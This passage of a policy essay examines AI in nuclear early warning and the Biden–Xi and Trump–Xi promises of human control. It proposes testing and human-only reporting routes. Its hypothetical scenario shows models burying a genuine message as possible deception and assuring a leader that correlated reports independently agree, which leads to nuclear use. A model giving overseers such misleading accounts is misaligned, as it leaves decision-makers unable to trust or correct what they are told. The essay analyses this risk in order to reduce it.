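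But the same article suggests that AI could help commanders pre-empt an enemy's nuclear strike more quickly. If Chinese leaders thought American software could find their launchers and help destroy them before they could be used, they would have a reason to launch sooner. Warning is most likely to calm a crisis when neither side believes the other could use it for a disarming strike.

Models could also help by giving fuller advice. Tired staff may settle on the most threatening explanation for a Chinese missile unit leaving its base. A model could quickly list innocent explanations and the evidence that would support each one, and draft a message to Beijing. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the greatest benefit lies in exploring many possible crises to learn where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. Staff can do this work in peacetime,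 when they have time to check it.

A second look can catch a false alarm, as it did in 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. A model that compared the warning with other sensors might have reached the same conclusion, but one that had learned to trust the satellites might have written a convincing report of an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that rules-based software makes consistent decisions that others can replicate. That makes it a useful independent check on a language model's account of a missile warning.

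Evidence that models can calm a crisis is about as limited as evidence that they inflame one. The calming evidence consists mainly of GPT-4's defensive play in the destroyer scenario, the peaceful endings when models set their own goals, and the results under Elbaum and Panter's gentler instructions. No public study shows a model helping real decision-makers step back from war.

Time pressure may also undo much of the benefit. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, thinks military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. A rushed staff is unlikely to ask for alternative explanations unless its procedures already require them. One such procedure, practised before a war, would require staff to give the commander a written case that the enemy's move is harmless along with any proposal to attack a possibly nuclear target.

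## Whether the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions would last

Either government could adopt such a procedure by itself. The two also made one promise to each other about control of nuclear weapons when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should make the decision to use them.

### Three accounts of one sentence

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." A separate sentence calls for prudence in developing military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts on 17 November. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" and leaves out military AI. A spokesperson's version published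 within four hours, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), uses "affirmed" and includes the sentence on military AI, so the omission from the main account probably means little.

More importantly, Biden and Xi signed no joint text, so the promise exists only as matching sentences in separate press statements. Those sentences don't mention AI, though in all three accounts they come straight after sentences about AI.

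Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and described the statement as a basic principle to build on. He had no assurance that Donald Trump, elected eleven days earlier, would keep to it. Even this agreement had been hard to reach. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that nuclear talks between the two governments had stalled, and that their first formal talks on AI, in May 2024, were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions.

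### What the sentence leaves out

The United States, Britain and France had already promised more than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a joint paper of July 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning and intelligence.

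China may have agreed to the Lima sentence because it was narrower than the "informing and executing" wording. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a document that used that wording at a summit on military AI in Seoul. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he declined to speak for China.

Under the Lima wording, either country may let models interpret early-warning data, summarise intelligence and draft nuclear targeting plans. Models may also pick targets for conventional strikes, including strikes that could push the other side towards nuclear use. The wording doesn't mention raising alert levels or moving launchers, which an enemy could mistake for preparations to attack. It also doesn't specify which human must decide. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons in emergencies if they could not reach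 him, and a similar arrangement would satisfy the wording.

### A leader who decides for himself

Suppose the United States has been striking Chinese airfields for two weeks, and one of them lies beside a nuclear missile base.

1. A warning model combines radar and satellite data and reports 12 missiles heading for the nuclear base. They are really aimed at the runway next to it.
2. A language model reads this report along with the night's intercepted messages. It concludes that an attack on China's nuclear forces has probably begun.
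3. A planning model takes that conclusion as its starting point. It estimates that the base will lose most of its missiles within 15 minutes, and offers three responses, two of them nuclear.
4. Washington sends a message explaining that it is attacking only the airfield. A model translates the message, marks it as possible deception and puts it on the last page of the leader's brief.
5. The leader asks his staff whether the warning could be false. They ask the language model, which replies that the warning, the intelligence summary and the damage estimate all agree.
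6. He thinks it over, picks a nuclear response and gives the order in person. Officers confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out.

China could keep to the Biden–Xi statement by having a person control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if AI models produced everything that person knew about an attack and every option they considered.

To put the leader's error in numbers, suppose he began the night thinking there was a 5% chance of an attack on his nuclear forces (odds of 1 to 19), and that each report is ten times as likely to appear if the attack is real as if it isn't.

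- three independent reports: odds of 1,000 to 19, or about 98%
- three reports that all rest on one radar reading: odds of 10 to 19, or about 34%

He believes he is in the first situation when he is in the second. A leader might launch at 98% and wait at 34%.

Human staffs can pass on false warnings too. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live American warning system and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which did not depend on the faulty display, and found no missiles. In the example, the leader's staff had no independent source to check.

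### National policies and the United Nations

American policy was clearest in 2024. In October the Biden administration issued a list of prohibited AI uses that barred national security agencies from removing a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. In December Congress adopted a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

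NSPM-11 has no list like the one from October, but Congress's statement doesn't depend on presidential memoranda. The Senate committee's proposed rule against nuclear launches by AI was still a bill in early December 2026.

Britain promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use. France made its commitment in the joint paper of the same year. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control in some form.

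In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten against, but the United States and Russia were among the opponents. American policy already required human control, so the United States was probably objecting to the UN setting terms for its nuclear forces rather than trying to keep open the option of automatic launch.

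### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. It is unclear whether they repeated the Lima sentence at either of the first two meetings. The Business Times' *Under human control* reports that in Washington on 24 September, Xi spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control", while Trump resisted limits. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to China's Foreign Ministry, cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

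The closest thing to a renewal came after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it mentions neither nuclear weapons nor an agreement on military operations. The US had not published its own account of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared just after the meeting.

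Bessent's version is wider than the Lima promise in one respect, because it covers major military operations, which surely include large conventional strikes as well as nuclear ones. But it requires only that a person be "involved", which is weaker than requiring a person to control the decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. A television remark by one government's finance minister is also a weaker commitment than matching statements from both governments.

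Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for talks on nuclear arms. The White House said afterwards that the three had reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and would hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The reaffirmed statement is about nuclear war in general and does not settle who or what may decide to use nuclear weapons.

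### Why leaders would want to keep the decision

The Lima promise is not legally binding, neither country can check whether the other is keeping it, and there is no penalty for breaking it. But in a war over Taiwan, both leaders would have good reasons of their own to keep it. American presidents have sole authority to order nuclear use, and Chinese party leaders insist on control over how far a war spreads. A system that could launch without their approval would also endanger its owner, since a fault or a hacker could start a nuclear war that neither leader wanted.

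Leaders would give up control mainly because they feared being killed or cut off before they could give an order. If an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the capital, an automatic response might look like the only way to deter the attack. Soviet leaders had this fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the final step to officers in a bunker. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and outsiders know about it mainly from the recollections of people who worked on such systems.

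Chinese leaders could come to share the fear if American strikes hit their command posts. They also have fewer weapons to lose. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for the United States. But China could respond by dispersing its missiles or delegating authority to generals. Either step would be dangerous in a crisis, even though it would not break the Lima promise.

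### Gas, submarines and cities

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War with stocks of it, and Germany also developed nerve agents. Neither side used gas on any scale on European battlefields, even when Germany was close to defeat. Each expected the other to retaliate, possibly against cities, and German planners wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Gas was also awkward for armies on the move, and the German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect.

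Moral scruples do not explain this restraint, because Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Japan used it in China, whose forces could not retaliate with gas. The restraint survived an accident in December 1943, when German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas for possible retaliation. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side responded with gas attacks.

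The rules for submarines broke down in the Second World War. Under a 1936 protocol that Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States had accepted, a submarine generally could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, apparently because its captain mistook her for an armed ship. Germany then loosened its orders to submarines step by step. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

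Obeying the submarine rule put submarines at a disadvantage. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning became an easy target, and the merchant ship could radio for help or open fire. Sinking cargo ships was also one of the most useful things submarines could do. The protocol was legally binding, unlike the Lima statement, but states still abandoned it. At Nuremberg, the judges did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the Allies had fought in the same way.

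Restraint in bombing cities lasted a little longer in western Europe. Britain at first forbade its bombers to attack targets where they might hit civilians, but it lifted much of this ban in May 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam. In August German aircraft bombed central London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany began its campaign against London two weeks later. Factories stood among houses and crews often missed, so each side could take the other's mistakes for policy, which made limits hard to keep.

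Keeping humans in control of the final nuclear decision is more like the ban on gas, because the line is fairly clear and crossing it would bring little military gain unless a leader feared being killed first. Limits on using models for warning, intelligence and planning would be closer to the submarine rule, because a force would lose useful speed every day it followed them. Conventional strikes near nuclear bases resemble the bombing of cities, since one miss could look deliberate.

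The comparison with gas is imperfect because soldiers would have noticed a gas attack at once and their side could have replied, whereas China could not tell whether a president or a program had ordered an American nuclear strike. Fear of retaliation for letting a program decide would therefore deter nobody. The promise would depend on each leader's own wish to stay in charge, which is probably strong enough to preserve it as written, even through a long war. That wish offers much less protection against a leader deciding on the basis of bad information from models.

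### Making the promise firmer

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in a signed joint text and extend it to "informing and executing" the decision. A signed text would make it harder for either side to claim later that the promise had lapsed. China might refuse the wider wording again. Both sides could also sign it but interpret "informing" differently, since almost any model that handles intelligence could inform a nuclear decision.

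Testing would make a wider promise more specific. Before the May summit, CSIS proposed that both countries test any AI used to support nuclear, military or crisis decisions before deploying it. The tests would look for a tendency to escalate, bias for or against particular countries, invented facts under uncertainty, vulnerability to planted instructions, and failure to preserve human choice. Neither side would have to share its models or secret data. The proposal's weakness is that each would therefore have to take the other's results on trust. The tests would still be worth running in private, because a faulty warning model first endangers the country that uses it. NSPM-11's testing requirement already gives the United States a basis for them.

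CSIS also wanted a standing channel through which leaders could learn whether an alarming signal reflected policy, a machine error or manipulation by a third party. The September agreement could provide one. But China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not fully resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A crisis over Taiwan may therefore close the new channel when both sides need it. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism that would include Russia. That mechanism might be harder to suspend over a quarrel between two of the three countries. Even an open line would not have helped the leader in the example, because a model had marked the American message as possible deception. Messages on such a line should reach leaders in full, through a human translator.

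Inspection would be the strongest check but also the least likely, because no nuclear power wants a rival to study its command system. Trump said in September, about AI in general, that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left. Even binding treaties with inspections can fail. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

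Even without the other's consent, each country could keep one route from its radars and satellites to its leader free of language models, with officers who read the original data and report separately. Building and staffing the route would cost money, and waiting for the second report might use up several of the few minutes available. Officers could also come to defer to the model's report. If they kept their own report independent, though, a leader would have at least one way to discover that three agreeing reports had all come from a single source.
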